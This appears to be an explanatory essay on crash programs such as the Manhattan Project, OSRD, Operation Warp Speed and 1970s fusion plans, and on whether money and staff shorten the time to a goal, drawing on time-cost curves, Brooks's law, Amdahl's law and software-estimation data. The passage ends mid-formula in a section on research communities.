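# Crash programs and how far money and manpower shorten the time to a goal

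## What a crash program is and what it means to shorten the time to a goal

A crash program is an effort given more money, staff and priority than normal so that it reaches a stated goal sooner. The phrase comes from the American military of the 1940s. In 1940 the Army Signal Corps built eighteen radar sets on a "crash" basis, bypassing its normal purchasing channels. The best-known crash programs were far larger. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, put the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at $37 billion in 2023 dollars. They give $177 billion for Apollo, which sent astronauts to the Moon, and $21 billion for Operation Warp Speed, the US program of 2020 and 2021 to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines.

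Judging whether such spending shortens the wait for a goal is harder than it looks, and requires a few terms. Effort means the resources applied to a goal per unit of time, measured in researchers or in inflation-adjusted money. A laboratory with 100 researchers applies twice the effort of one with 50. Calendar time is the time that passes, regardless of how many people are working. Apollo took eleven years of calendar time, from 1961 to 1972. A researcher-year is one researcher working for one year, so 50 researchers supply 200 researcher-years in four years. The counterfactual date is when people would have reached the goal without the surge. If a vaccine arrives in 2020 and ordinary work would have delivered it in 2023, the counterfactual date is 2023 and the surge saved three years.

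### Three ways of buying time

In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) looks back on his work with M. J. Peck in the early 1960s on how weapons projects save time. Such projects can assign more talent, overlap steps that would normally follow one another, or support several approaches to the same problem at once, though each method has its own drawbacks.

Adding staff to a task brings diminishing returns. Kelley and Walker, who devised a computer method for scheduling construction at the chemical company DuPont, described this problem in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959). A manager may have ten men for a job with working space for only five. They gave every job a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a shorter "crash duration", the fastest anyone could do it. Cost rises between the two, partly because bigger crews get in each other's way. Some steps also cannot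 start until others finish. For example, nobody can pour concrete until the forms are up. If extra staff cannot shorten such a step, it is a serial step, and a chain of serial steps sets a minimum duration for the whole project.

Where the extra people go matters a good deal. Kelley and Walker tested their method on a $10 million chemical plant, divided into 393 jobs. Their method produced a schedule two months shorter than the official one at no extra cost, and could cut a further two months for 1% more in variable direct cost. This was possible because only about 10% of the jobs were critical, meaning that a delay in them would delay the whole plant. They thought a manager who did not know this would protest, quote a cost many times higher and then hurry every job, which they called an "across-the-board" crash program. The savings were only on paper, since DuPont did not run the project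 by the team's schedules. Building a plant is also much more predictable than research.

Concurrency means starting a later stage, such as building a factory, before the earlier stage has finished. The risk is having to do work twice. Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, collected cases where concurrency succeeded and cases where it failed. The Pershing I missile was approved for production more than two years before field testing began, and still met its main goals without significant delays or cost increases. The B-1B bomber was approved about three years before its development tests were due to end, and serious faults later turned up in its equipment for jamming Soviet radar. The Army bought 146 of its DIVAD anti-aircraft guns before it gave up on them in 1985. More recently GAO, the audit office of the US Congress,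 found that over 125 F-35 fighters a year were being built while required tests were still unfinished. GAO had warned, in a report covered by Defense One (2022), that the more planes the manufacturers build before testing ends, the more they may have to refit.

Glass also compared fourteen weapons programs of the 1970s and found that the degree of concurrency explained about 14% of the variation in cost growth and only a couple of percent of the variation in delay. These results don't show whether concurrency saves time, because Glass measured delay against each program's own plan, and a program that counts on concurrency has probably promised an earlier date.

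Parallel approaches are possible solutions that people pursue at the same time, hoping at least one works. Scherer writes that US officials initially backed five ways of making material for the atomic bomb, expecting each to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. The cost of this strategy is the money spent on approaches that turn out to be unnecessary.

Extra approaches also help less when they share a weakness. D'Souza and colleagues consider four COVID-19 vaccine candidates, each with an estimated 28.8% chance of success. If the four were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 74.3%. But three of them used the same technique, inactivated virus, which might have failed against this disease altogether. Accounting for that shared risk lowers the chance to 63.1%. Replacing one of the three with a candidate based on messenger RNA, a newer technique, raises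 it to 65.8%, even though that candidate is less likely to succeed on its own.

### The time-cost curve

On a graph with a project's duration along the bottom and its total cost up the side, the unhurried project is at the right. As the duration gets shorter, the cost rises gently, then steeply, and the line becomes almost vertical at a minimum duration that no amount of money can reduce. Kelley and Walker's method shows one reason for this shape. A sensible manager first speeds up the critical jobs that are cheapest to shorten. As those get shorter, other jobs become critical too, and saving another week means paying to speed up more of them.

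Uncertainty produces the same curve even if nobody ever gets in anybody's way. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, imagines ten approaches to a problem, each with a 20% chance of success and each taking one period to try. The chance that at least one of the ten works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89, whether a laboratory tries them all together or one after another. The expected cost differs, because a laboratory that goes one by one can stop at the first success. With N approaches spread evenly over T periods, a cost of M for each approach and a chance q that any one of them fails, the expected cost is

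E(C) = (NM/T) × [1 + q^(N/T) + q^(2N/T) + … + q^((T−1)N/T)]

The laboratory always pays for the first batch, but pays for each later batch only if every earlier one has failed. The model gives the following results for the ten approaches.

| Schedule | Expected duration, in periods | Expected cost, in approaches paid for |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Two at a time | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Five at a time | 1.3 | 6.6 |
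| All ten at once | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Trying two approaches at a time instead of one saves two periods and adds the cost of half an approach. Trying all ten at once instead of five at a time saves a third of a period and adds the cost of more than three approaches. No amount of money gets the duration below one period. The model also leaves out learning. If the laboratory learns something from each failure about what to try next, working in sequence becomes even more attractive.

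General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted at a meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. This may be true for very slow projects, because overhead costs accumulate until a project ends. A 2019 article in Communications of the ACM reported no consensus among published studies on whether stretching a software project past its normal duration lowers or raises its cost.

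Scherer retells a numerical example that the economist Richard Nelson gave in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter and can build one prototype or several, at $10 million and 20 months each, before it knows which designs will be easy to finish. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. Building two in parallel lowers these to $88 million and 50.8 months. Scherer replied that Nelson had overlooked a cheaper plan, which was to build one prototype, drop it if it looks bad, and start another, up to three times. That plan costs $80.4 million and takes 65.7 months. So a poorly planned project can be made both faster and cheaper, but speeding up a project that is already well planned costs more money.

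The more a goal is worth, the further left on the curve it makes sense to go. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the pandemic was costing the United States $26 billion a day, while the budget for Warp Speed was $18 billion by most accounts. At that rate, ending the pandemic one day sooner would save more than the program's whole budget, so even the steep part of the curve is well worth paying for.

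### Two elasticities

Researchers use two easily confused measures of how expensive time is. Time-cost elasticity is the percentage by which a project's total cost rises when its managers cut its duration by 1%. The elasticity of time to success is the percentage by which the time to a goal falls when effort rises by 1%.

Suppose a project needs 100 researchers for ten years, or 1,000 researcher-years. Adding one researcher raises effort by 1%. If the work then finishes in 9.95 years, which is 0.5% sooner, the elasticity of time to success is 0.5. The project now uses 101 × 9.95, or about 1,005 researcher-years. Total cost has risen by 0.5% for a 0.5% cut in duration, so the time-cost elasticity is 1. If the extra researcher had shortened the project by only 0.25%, the elasticity of time to success would be 0.25 and the time-cost elasticity would be 3.

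If staff are the only cost and wages do not change, a project with an elasticity of time to success of e has a time-cost elasticity of (1 − e)/e. A project is easier to speed up when its elasticity of time to success is high and its time-cost elasticity is low.

### Why "fast and expensive" does not show that money made it fast

How much time Operation Warp Speed saved depends on when companies would have produced a COVID-19 vaccine without it, which nobody could observe. They could build on a decade of publicly funded research into coronaviruses and messenger RNA, and would presumably have produced some vaccine without the program. The program is often credited with cutting a ten-year process to ten months, but that comparison uses the time earlier vaccines typically took.

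The same is true of any crash program. Scherer noted in 1966 that the tradeoff between time and cost is exceptionally difficult to measure, because hardly anyone can run a research project twice under controlled conditions. Governments also tend to fund goals that experts already think are close, and researchers might have reached those goals fairly soon anyway.

Comparing different projects does not solve the problem. Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, studied research that US defense contractors ran on their own initiative. In basic research, projects that lasted 1% longer used 1.27% more professional labor. This is probably because hard problems take longer and also need more people, not because finishing sooner saves money. Williamson cites a correlation of 0.57 between schedule and cost variance in weapons programs, which probably has a similar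 explanation, since programs in trouble run both late and over budget.

One way to estimate the counterfactual date is to ask the people in charge. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, used managers' estimates to work out how fast firms should have carried out their projects. Glass suggested a more systematic method for weapons, in which the Pentagon would draw up a second plan for its most important overlapping programs, with as little overlap as possible. It would update this plan as the work went on so that analysts could later compare the two. The result would still be an estimate, but a better one than most crash programs have.

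People who want a crash program point to the ones that worked. The Congressional Research Service (2008) listed energy bills with names like the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence and the New Apollo Energy Act. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most people who invoke the Manhattan Project frame it as primarily scientific, although much of the work was building production plants.

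D'Souza and colleagues warn that past successes can be seductive, and their own list shows how hard it is to avoid favoring them. They asked an AI chatbot for important US government projects with a tangible goal and a deadline, and kept those that cost more than $1 billion. Of the seven innovation programs left, only the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s program for a space-based missile shield, clearly fell short of its goal. The list omits the failed crash programs of the 1940s against anthrax, which the paper mentions elsewhere. It is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often crash programs succeed.

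### Three views, and what they mean for forecasts of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Researchers have pursued it since 1956, and some forecasters use the failure so far to estimate the chance of success in the years ahead. Their estimates depend on whether they measure the effort so far in calendar years or researcher-years. The last ten years are a seventh of the seventy-year record, but they contain nearly two thirds of its researcher-years if the field has grown by 11% a year throughout. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 forecast, Davidson gave a central estimate of 4% for AGI by 2036 when counting calendar years and 8% when counting growth in total researcher-years. Which unit is right depends on whether extra effort brings a goal nearer.

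There are three main views on how far money and manpower shorten the time to a goal. The first is that enough of both will bring the goal sooner, though at a rising cost. The second is that some work cannot be hurried, because it consists of steps that must be done in order or because newcomers slow down the people already there. The third, held by D'Souza and colleagues, is that a surge works only when the science is ready. They write that crash programs can consolidate and apply new science but rarely generate it. They contrast a wartime commission that built on research from the 1930s and produced a licensed flu vaccine in under two years with the failed programs against anthrax, which scientists understood much less well.

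Much of the disagreement over whether more effort can speed up a project is about how much of the work must be done in sequence and how quickly returns fall as staff grows. Whether a project is ready depends instead on what people already knew when the money arrived, and on whether anyone could have judged that at the time.

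## The view that money and people buy time

On the view that money and people buy time, there is nearly always some way to spend more and finish sooner, and an important enough goal justifies the cost, even if it is high.

Scherer's 1966 model is the clearest argument that money and people buy time. It deals with problems that have many possible solutions, each unlikely to work. Scherer repeats the story that Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials before he found a good filament for the light bulb. In Scherer's example of ten approaches with a 20% chance each, testing them all at once instead of one by one cuts the expected wait from 4.5 periods to one, for a little over twice the cost. The laboratory saves time without anyone working faster or harder, because it no longer waits for one result before it starts the next test.

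The cost of hurrying rises faster and faster because the laboratory is less likely to need each later approach. If it tries them one at a time, it reaches the second 80% of the time, so starting that one alongside the first adds only 20% of its cost to the expected total. It reaches the tenth only 13% of the time, so starting that one on the first day adds 87% of its cost.

Hurrying also costs more when the laboratory wants to be more certain of success. Scherer compared projects that ran every approach in one period with projects that spread them over 25 periods. The one-period projects cost about 1.4 times as much when the overall chance of success was 50%, twice as much at 80%, and 4.3 times as much at 99%.

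Managers can save a little money by starting with a few approaches and trying more only if the first ones fail. For 60 approaches, each with a 5% chance of success, spread over six periods, the cheapest schedule tries 6 in the first period and 17 in the last. It costs only 3.3% less than trying ten in every period.

### What learning changes, and when speed is worth the price

The case for a crash program is weaker when lessons from one approach can improve the next. Those lessons make slower schedules both quicker and cheaper, but they come too late to help a schedule that starts every approach at once. In a field where each failure is informative, a crash program will therefore save less time than the simple model predicts.

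Running several approaches at once may also save money, because teams working side by side can swap ideas, share expensive equipment or try harder because they have rivals. If these effects were strong enough, parallel work would be cheaper as well as faster. Scherer doubted that they usually are. He thought ideas pass more easily from one attempt to the next than between simultaneous ones, and that the benefits of competition peak with only a few rivals. He also warned that teams inside one organization tend to follow whatever line its leaders favor, citing the US Air Force's early emphasis on "heat sink" designs for missiles re-entering the atmosphere.

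The case that parallel work improves quality is stronger. If a laboratory tries 50 approaches, each with a 5% chance of working, it has a 10% chance of getting five or more that work, and it can then choose the best. A laboratory that stops at its first success may miss a better solution.

The more valuable a solution is, the more it is worth spending to get it sooner. Suppose each of the ten approaches costs $1 million, and ignore interest. Trying two at a time instead of one pays if the solution is worth more than about $340,000 per period. Moving from two to five pays above about $2 million per period, and from five to all ten above about $15 million. Trying all ten at once is easily justified for a weapon that might decide a war, but probably not for a slightly better light bulb.

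Scherer also simulated projects in which managers chose how many approaches to try and how long to spend on them. Profits depended mainly on how many approaches they ran per period, especially early on, and the best number rose with the value of the solution. When Scherer returned to the model in 2011, he found that the best number was also higher when each approach was less likely to succeed, and that mixing parallel and sequential work earned more. The model therefore supports spending heavily on speed in some cases, but it does not support the belief he often heard in military circles that running everything at once is always best.

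### The wartime research office

The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) put this view into practice. It organized civilian research for the military during the Second World War under the engineer Vannevar Bush. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) reports that OSRD's spending grew from $6.2 million in its first budget year to $142.5 million two years later. The office eventually spent over $536 million, or nearly $8 billion in 2020 dollars.

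The office chose contractors first for their ability to deliver outstanding results quickly. It considered cost last, to choose between otherwise equal candidates. Irvin Stewart, its executive secretary, later wrote that "the need for speed hung like a sword" over its leaders. To attract good researchers, the office initially paid universities an extra 50% of their labor costs for overhead, and companies an extra 100%. When its accountants reviewed the largest contractors after the war, they found that about half had received too much and a tenth too little. Contractors usually began work weeks or months before signing a contract. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in November 1940, several months before its contract was final.

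When the office was unsure which solution would work, it often backed rival ones, as it did with methods of making material for the atomic bomb. With penicillin, companies could try to grow the drug in mold or synthesize it chemically. The office's medical leaders expected synthesis to be cheaper and more feasible on a large scale, but they supported both methods. Bush thought the problem "so important that no leads should be neglected". Synthesis, the method they had favored, proved surprisingly hard and delivered nothing useful during the war, while monthly production from mold rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945.

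Its search for a malaria drug went less well. The office supported research or tests on over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The search produced chloroquine, but that became a very important treatment only after the war. During the war, the army gained more from proper testing of atabrine, a drug that was already on sale before the war. Soldiers used it once researchers had established that it was safe and effective.

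Parallel approaches can also hinder each other. Some companies reportedly hesitated to build plants for making penicillin from mold because synthesis might make the plants worthless. The office concentrated its radar work in a laboratory at MIT rather than spreading it out, because physicists already understood the basic principles and the parts of a radar set have to work together. The laboratory employed over 4,000 people at its peak.

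The economic defense of this spending is that, in a crisis, spending too little on research is likely to do far more harm than spending too much, as Gross and Sampat (2021) argue in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*. Since nobody can work out the right amount in advance, governments should err on the high side and accept that some of the money will be wasted.

This is a good argument for paying for speed, but it doesn't show how much time the money saved. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that without a counterfactual nobody can be certain which features of the office were essential, and that much of the evidence comes from people who ran it. The penicillin case is strong evidence for backing more than one approach but weaker evidence about how much time was saved, because the companies paid for most of the plants themselves and might have built some of them without the office's encouragement.

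### A fusion plan with a date for every budget

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) states the view more precisely than most. It sets out five levels of funding, called "Logics", for research into fusion power, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. For each level, it estimates when the research would lead to a working demonstration power plant.

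| Level of funding | Demonstration plant running | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No total given |
| II. Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

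From level II to level IV, the planners expected a faster program to be cheaper overall, because a slow program has to run its laboratories for longer. They put operating costs at $10.1 billion for level II and $8.3 billion for level IV. Level V would have reversed the saving, because officials would have granted every reasonable request immediately and built many more machines. Spending on construction and major equipment would have risen from $5.7 billion at level IV to $10.8 billion. The total would have been over a third higher, for a plant that arrived a few years earlier. This is the usual time-cost curve, including the slow end, where delay adds to the cost.

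The dates also depended on physics. The planners' leading design was the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that holds hot gas in place with magnets. At level III, they expected a tokamak power plant in 1995 if the physics and engineering results went well over the next few years, and in 2005 if they went badly. By the planners' own figures, then, luck could shift the date by ten years, which is not much less than the gap of about fifteen years between funding levels II and V.

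The government never tried the faster schedules. According to Rowberg (2000) in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a Congressional Research Service history, the administration chose a slower pace than a plant in the late 1990s required. Congress's atomic energy committee called the delay unacceptable and authorized more money. In 1978 the program received $325 million, slightly more than the $303 million planned for level II. By 1990 its funding had fallen to about $173 million in 1978 dollars, while level II called for $613 million. From 1978 to 2000 it received about $4.7 billion in 1978 dollars, roughly a third of the cheapest total in the plan.

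Congress endorsed a fast schedule in a 1980 law that set a target of 2000 for a demonstration plant, but it never provided the money. One reason may be that Congress budgets year by year. In 1979 the Department of Energy had estimated that a plant would cost $12.1 billion in total if finished in 1995 and $11.9 billion if finished in 2000. By that estimate, saving five years would add only $0.2 billion, a time-cost elasticity of about 0.06 counting from 1981. But the faster schedule needed more than $1 billion a year at its peak, and the slower one $700 million. Rowberg thinks these annual sums were probably the main reason the department did not go ahead.

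The physicist Stephen Dean chaired the committee that drew up the 1976 plan. He writes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the United States never built another major machine on the path to a magnetic fusion power plant after the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, begun in the 1970s. By the mid-1990s that machine and a European one had produced over 10 million watts of fusion power, but could sustain it for only a few seconds.

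So the absence of a fusion plant in 1998 does not refute the planners, because nobody met their conditions. People who blame the budget can point to the planners' warning that a program funded at an arbitrary level might never produce a practical power plant. But the outcome doesn't support the planners either, because someone who thinks the physics was too hard would have expected it too. By 1983 Congress believed that practical fusion power was a very long way off and would need considerable basic research. The planners also worked for the program that would have received the money, which is a reason to be careful with their dates.

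### Calls for new crash programs

People with urgent problems still turn to the wartime example. *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) describes how policymakers quickly called for a Manhattan Project for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, and how people who want faster progress on climate change commonly cite the same model. A task force of the House Armed Services Committee invoked the war effort for artificial intelligence in 2020. Advocates usually argue that the problem is urgent, the benefits of solving it are enormous and normal research is too slow.

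Fusion has also regained some official attention. The Department of Energy announced a new Office of Fusion on November 20, 2025, according to Fusion Energy Base's *Recalling a prediction of the 1996 US fusion restructuring plan*. The department had run fusion as a program to develop an energy source until 1996, when deep budget cuts led it to focus mainly on the science. The new office's relevance to this view depends on whether large budgets follow, since an office alone is not a crash program.

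Gross and Sampat are sympathetic to these ambitions but think many people copy the wrong model. They prefer the OSRD, which worked on dozens of problems at once, to the Manhattan Project, which grew out of it. Operation Warp Speed concentrated on vaccines and had no equivalent for tests, treatments or safety in schools and workplaces. They also see limits to the OSRD's methods. The military told the office what it needed and then used the results, whereas a response to climate change depends on many governments, companies and households adopting new technology. Extra research money may speed up invention without speeding up adoption much.

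### What the view predicts

If money and people shorten the time to a goal, a field that gains both should reach its goals sooner, and one that loses them should take longer. Each further increase should help less. In Scherer's example, doubling the number of approaches tried at a time from one to two cuts the expected duration by 44%, while doubling it from five to ten cuts the duration by 25%. Forecasters often express the strength of the effect as lambda, an exponent that equals 1 if doubling the number of people doubles the speed of research and is lower if returns diminish.

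The example assumes that researchers can name ten plausible approaches on the first day and have the staff to test them. People who hold this view think most fields are close enough to that, with enough untried ideas and enough capable people waiting for funds. They therefore expect more effort to bring earlier success in those fields, even when nobody yet knows which approach will work.

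## The view that some work cannot be hurried: Brooks's law and serial steps

A project can use extra money to hire more people, but they take time to become useful, and some may have nothing to do until others finish. Frederick Brooks made this argument famous after managing OS/360, the operating system IBM wrote in the 1960s for its System/360 computers.

IBM announced the System/360 computers in April 1964 and planned for versions of OS/360 to run on every model. The software was late, and IBM had to create three other operating systems for the smallest machines, according to the Computer History Museum. Brooks recalled in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that OS/360 also cost several times the estimate, used too much memory and ran poorly until IBM had released several new versions. Over 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, including clerks, writers and machine operators. Brooks estimated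 that the project took about 5,000 person-years from 1963 through 1966.

The architects on Brooks's project, a small group who decided how the system should behave, were late with the detailed specification, and a much larger group of programmers was waiting for it. The programmers offered to write it themselves and finish on time. The architects warned that the programmers would be just as late and do a worse job. Brooks let them try, and both warnings came true, according to a retelling by Cadence, a company that makes chip-design software.

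From this experience Brooks drew what people now call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He introduced it with the words "oversimplifying outrageously". The law is about late projects, and Brooks thought a small team would be too slow to build a very large system. He imagined ten people writing OS/360, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, with another sevenfold gain because a small team needs less communication. They would still have needed ten years.

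### Training, communication and work that does not divide

New people have to learn the project, usually from those already doing the work. Brooks gives the example of a 12-person-month job planned for three people over four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. If the manager underestimated only that quarter, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people to get back on schedule. One of the three experienced people spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress. At the end of that month, the team of five has one month left for at least seven person-months of work.

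Brooks concluded that the project would finish just as late as if the manager had added nobody. Training alone does not fully explain this delay. The original three people would have finished five months after the project began, while five people could finish the remaining seven person-months of work at about 4.4 months. For the newcomers to save no time, dividing the job among five people instead of three, and the extra testing this requires, would have to add another three person-months. Brooks expected this extra work to be substantial but gave no figure.

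The result is quite different if the manager underestimated the whole job. Then 18 person-months remain, and the original three people need six more months. Brooks was sure that adding six people would make matters worse, but left the calculation to the reader. Suppose all nine people spend the first month only on training. They could then finish in two more months, three months sooner than the original team. Reorganizing would have to make the remaining work two and a half times as large to cancel that gain.

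As a team grows, the time spent on communication rises faster than the time spent on training. If everyone in a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 190 for twenty. Suppose coordination takes each pair a combined 2% of one person's working time. A team of ten then does the work of 9.1 people who had no need to coordinate, and a team of twenty does the work of 16.2. Output peaks at about fifty people, who do the work of 25.5, and falls to the work of one person in a team of a hundred.

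Some work cannot be divided among workers. Brooks's best-known example is that bearing a child takes nine months, however many women are assigned to it. In software the main difficulty is debugging, since programmers often have to fix one fault before they can find the next. Brooks set aside a third of a schedule for planning, a sixth for writing code and half for testing. If extra programmers can speed up only the writing, they can shorten the schedule by at most a sixth.

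### The serial limit

Suppose serial steps take up a share s of a project's normal duration, and the rest of the work divides perfectly. Multiplying effort by m then changes the duration from 1 to

s + (1 − s)/m

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, an architect of the System/360. If s is 0.2, a project that normally takes ten years has two years of serial steps. The table assumes that everyone is paid for the whole project.

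| Effort multiplied by | Duration, in years | Speed-up | Total cost, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 20.8 |

No budget can make the work go more than five times faster. Ten times the effort achieves 90% of the possible time saving. Raising that to a hundred times saves about nine more months but costs over seven times as much.

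The formula overestimates how much time large teams save, because it leaves out training and communication. It may also underestimate the possible savings, because it treats the serial share as fixed, and managers can sometimes reduce that share by reorganizing the work.

### What project records show

The engineer Barry Boehm studied 63 software projects, mostly in aerospace, and found that the cheapest schedule, in months, is about 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in person-months. A job of 1,000 person-months is therefore cheapest over 25 months, with an average of 40 people. Costs rise steeply on faster schedules, and hardly any project finished in less than three quarters of the cheapest time, no matter how many people worked on it. Brooks (1995), in *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, took these findings as solid support for the view that some work cannot be hurried.

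By this formula, the cheapest schedule for the 5,000 person-years of work on OS/360 would have been about eight years, but IBM did that work in four. Either the formula does not hold for such large projects, or much of the work was needed only because IBM hurried.

Steve McConnell, who writes about software estimation, later plotted several published studies and cost models on one graph. They differed on how much hurrying adds to a project's cost, but none showed a saving of more than 25% of the normal schedule. An article in Communications of the ACM calls this the "Shortest Possible Schedule" theorem and adds that it is also good news, because a well-run project can cut twelve months to nine. Some of the curves come from models, which makes their agreement a little less impressive. The limit also applies to projects that already have a sensible number of people, so a badly understaffed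 project may be able to save more than a quarter of its time.

Putnam and Thayer describe another widely used model, the "software equation". In its usual form, the effort needed for a program of a given size is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the time allowed. Cutting the schedule by 10% therefore raises effort by 52%, and cutting it by 25% more than triples it.

Lawrence Putnam, who developed the equation, founded QSM, which sells estimation software and keeps a database of finished projects. Its analysts have repeatedly compared large and small teams that wrote programs of similar length. *History is the Key to Estimation Success* (Armel, 2016) used 1,060 projects. QSM's *Haste Makes Waste When You Over-Staff to Achieve Schedule Compression* drew on a database of over 13,000 projects, and *4 Key Studies on Team Size* (Pendergrass, 2019) summarizes a comparison of 390 projects.

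| Source and program size | Teams compared | Time saved by larger teams | Effort or cost | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armel, 5,000 lines of code | 5 or more people against 4 or fewer | 24% | 3 times | Over 2 times |
| Armel, 50,000 lines | 5 or more against 4 or fewer | 6% | 4 times | 3 times |
| QSM, 100,000 lines | 32 against 4 | About a week | 7 times | Over 5 times |
| Pendergrass, 10,000 and 20,000 lines | 9 or more against fewer than 4 | About 30% | 4.5 times | 6 times |

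The larger teams gained so little time partly because they had to fix their extra defects. They still finished slightly sooner, so these figures support a steep time-cost curve rather than Brooks's law. When QSM tested the law itself, it found that projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average, although they cost between three and almost eight times as much.

All of these comparisons may make large teams look worse than they are, since harder projects probably get more people, as in Lichtenberg's data on defense contractors. Brooks recognized this problem in an article also called *The Mythical Man-Month*, where he discussed four programs of similar length. Programmers produced about 600 words of code a year on the control programs and 2,200 on the translators, which convert code from one language to another. Brooks wrote that "one can't be sure" whether the control programs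 had needed more people because they were more complicated, or had taken longer because more people worked on them.

### Whether late hiring makes a project later

Simulations avoid this problem, since researchers can run the same imaginary project with and without the extra staff. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick did this in 1991 with a model of a medium-sized project in which newcomers learn gradually and take up their colleagues' time. Adding people to a late project always raised its cost but did not always delay it further. Hiring early was much safer, because newcomers slow the work at first and need weeks to make up for it. *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimiliation*, a related simulation study by Abdel-Hamid, found that the rates at which people left, arrived and settled in could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%.

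Richard Stutzke reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model. He checked it against a real project that fell behind schedule halfway through, doubled its staff and still met its original deadline. This one case refutes the law as a universal rule, though not as a rule of thumb. Brooks replied that neither model included the work of dividing the job up again, which he had often found difficult. He still considered his law the best rough approximation and a useful warning to managers who instinctively add people.

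McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, argued that the law seems true mostly because software schedules are so bad. He cited a survey in which the average business project overran its schedule by 120%. When a manager hires people and the project then misses its new deadline, the newcomers get the blame, but the deadline may never have been realistic. Teams that believe they are three weeks from the end are often six months away, which is long enough for new people to become useful. McConnell offered no test of his own, but the arithmetic of Brooks's example supports him, since adding people saved little time when the manager had misjudged a quarter of the job and a lot when the manager had misjudged all of it.

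How fast a project can absorb people also matters. Brooks cites an estimate by Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can increase its staff by up to 30% a year without disrupting the informal ways people work together. At that rate, it takes over two and a half years to double the staff and almost nine years to multiply it by ten. The 30% rate can't be a general limit, since the wartime radar laboratory at MIT grew from nothing to over 4,000 people in under five years.

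### Open-source projects

Open-source software, which volunteers and companies write in public, gives researchers far more projects to study, but they have reached opposite conclusions about team size. One study of 58 projects, with more than 30,000 developers, found that productivity fell as teams grew. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette defend the opposite finding, that twice as many contributors produce more than twice as much. The title contrasts Aristotle's idea of a whole greater than its parts with the Ringelmann effect, in which each person contributes less as a group grows.

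Part of the disagreement may come from which projects people study. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), by different researchers, covered only projects with fewer than 20 contributors and also found superlinear output, but the effect weakened once a team had more than ten members. Productivity was higher when a few developers did most of the work and others helped occasionally. Brooks had favored a similar arrangement, the "surgical team", in which one programmer designs and writes the code and up to nine others provide support.

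In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues tried to settle the matter using what they believed was the largest carefully selected collection of projects for this purpose from GitHub, a website that hosts code. According to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), a re-examination of the study, several measures of productivity fell as teams grew. Gote and colleagues concluded that Brooks's law applies.

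That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If ten people are each 80% as productive as five people were, the ten still produce 60% more in total. This is a case of diminishing returns, but Brooks's law applies only if the whole team slows down. Open-source projects also rarely have deadlines. The superlinear results are hard to interpret too, because volunteers tend to join projects that are already busy, so high output may attract contributors as well as result from them.

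### From software to research

Research has serial steps that are even harder to shorten than debugging. If doctors want to know whether patients are still healthy five years after a treatment, they have to wait five years. More staff can run more such trials at once but cannot shorten the wait.

Researchers also need to understand one result before they can choose the next experiment. Suppose a discovery takes six year-long experiments, each depending on the result of the last. Extra laboratories can save time only by running follow-up experiments before the earlier results are known. If every experiment has two possible results, running all the possible follow-ups at once shortens the work from six years to one but takes 63 experiments instead of six. With ten possible results each time, it takes 111,111 experiments. Scherer's parallel approaches work well when researchers can list the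 options at the start, but they become prohibitively expensive when the options depend on a long chain of earlier results.

Keeping up with other people's results also takes time. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) modeled this mathematically in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*. In the model, each researcher has a level of knowledge and acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. Each action is either an innovation, which raises the researcher's level by one, or an assimilation, which raises it to the level of someone who knows more.

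In the most favorable version, everyone can see who knows most. Researchers at the front innovate and everyone else catches up with them. The front then advances at a speed of about

√(2N/π)

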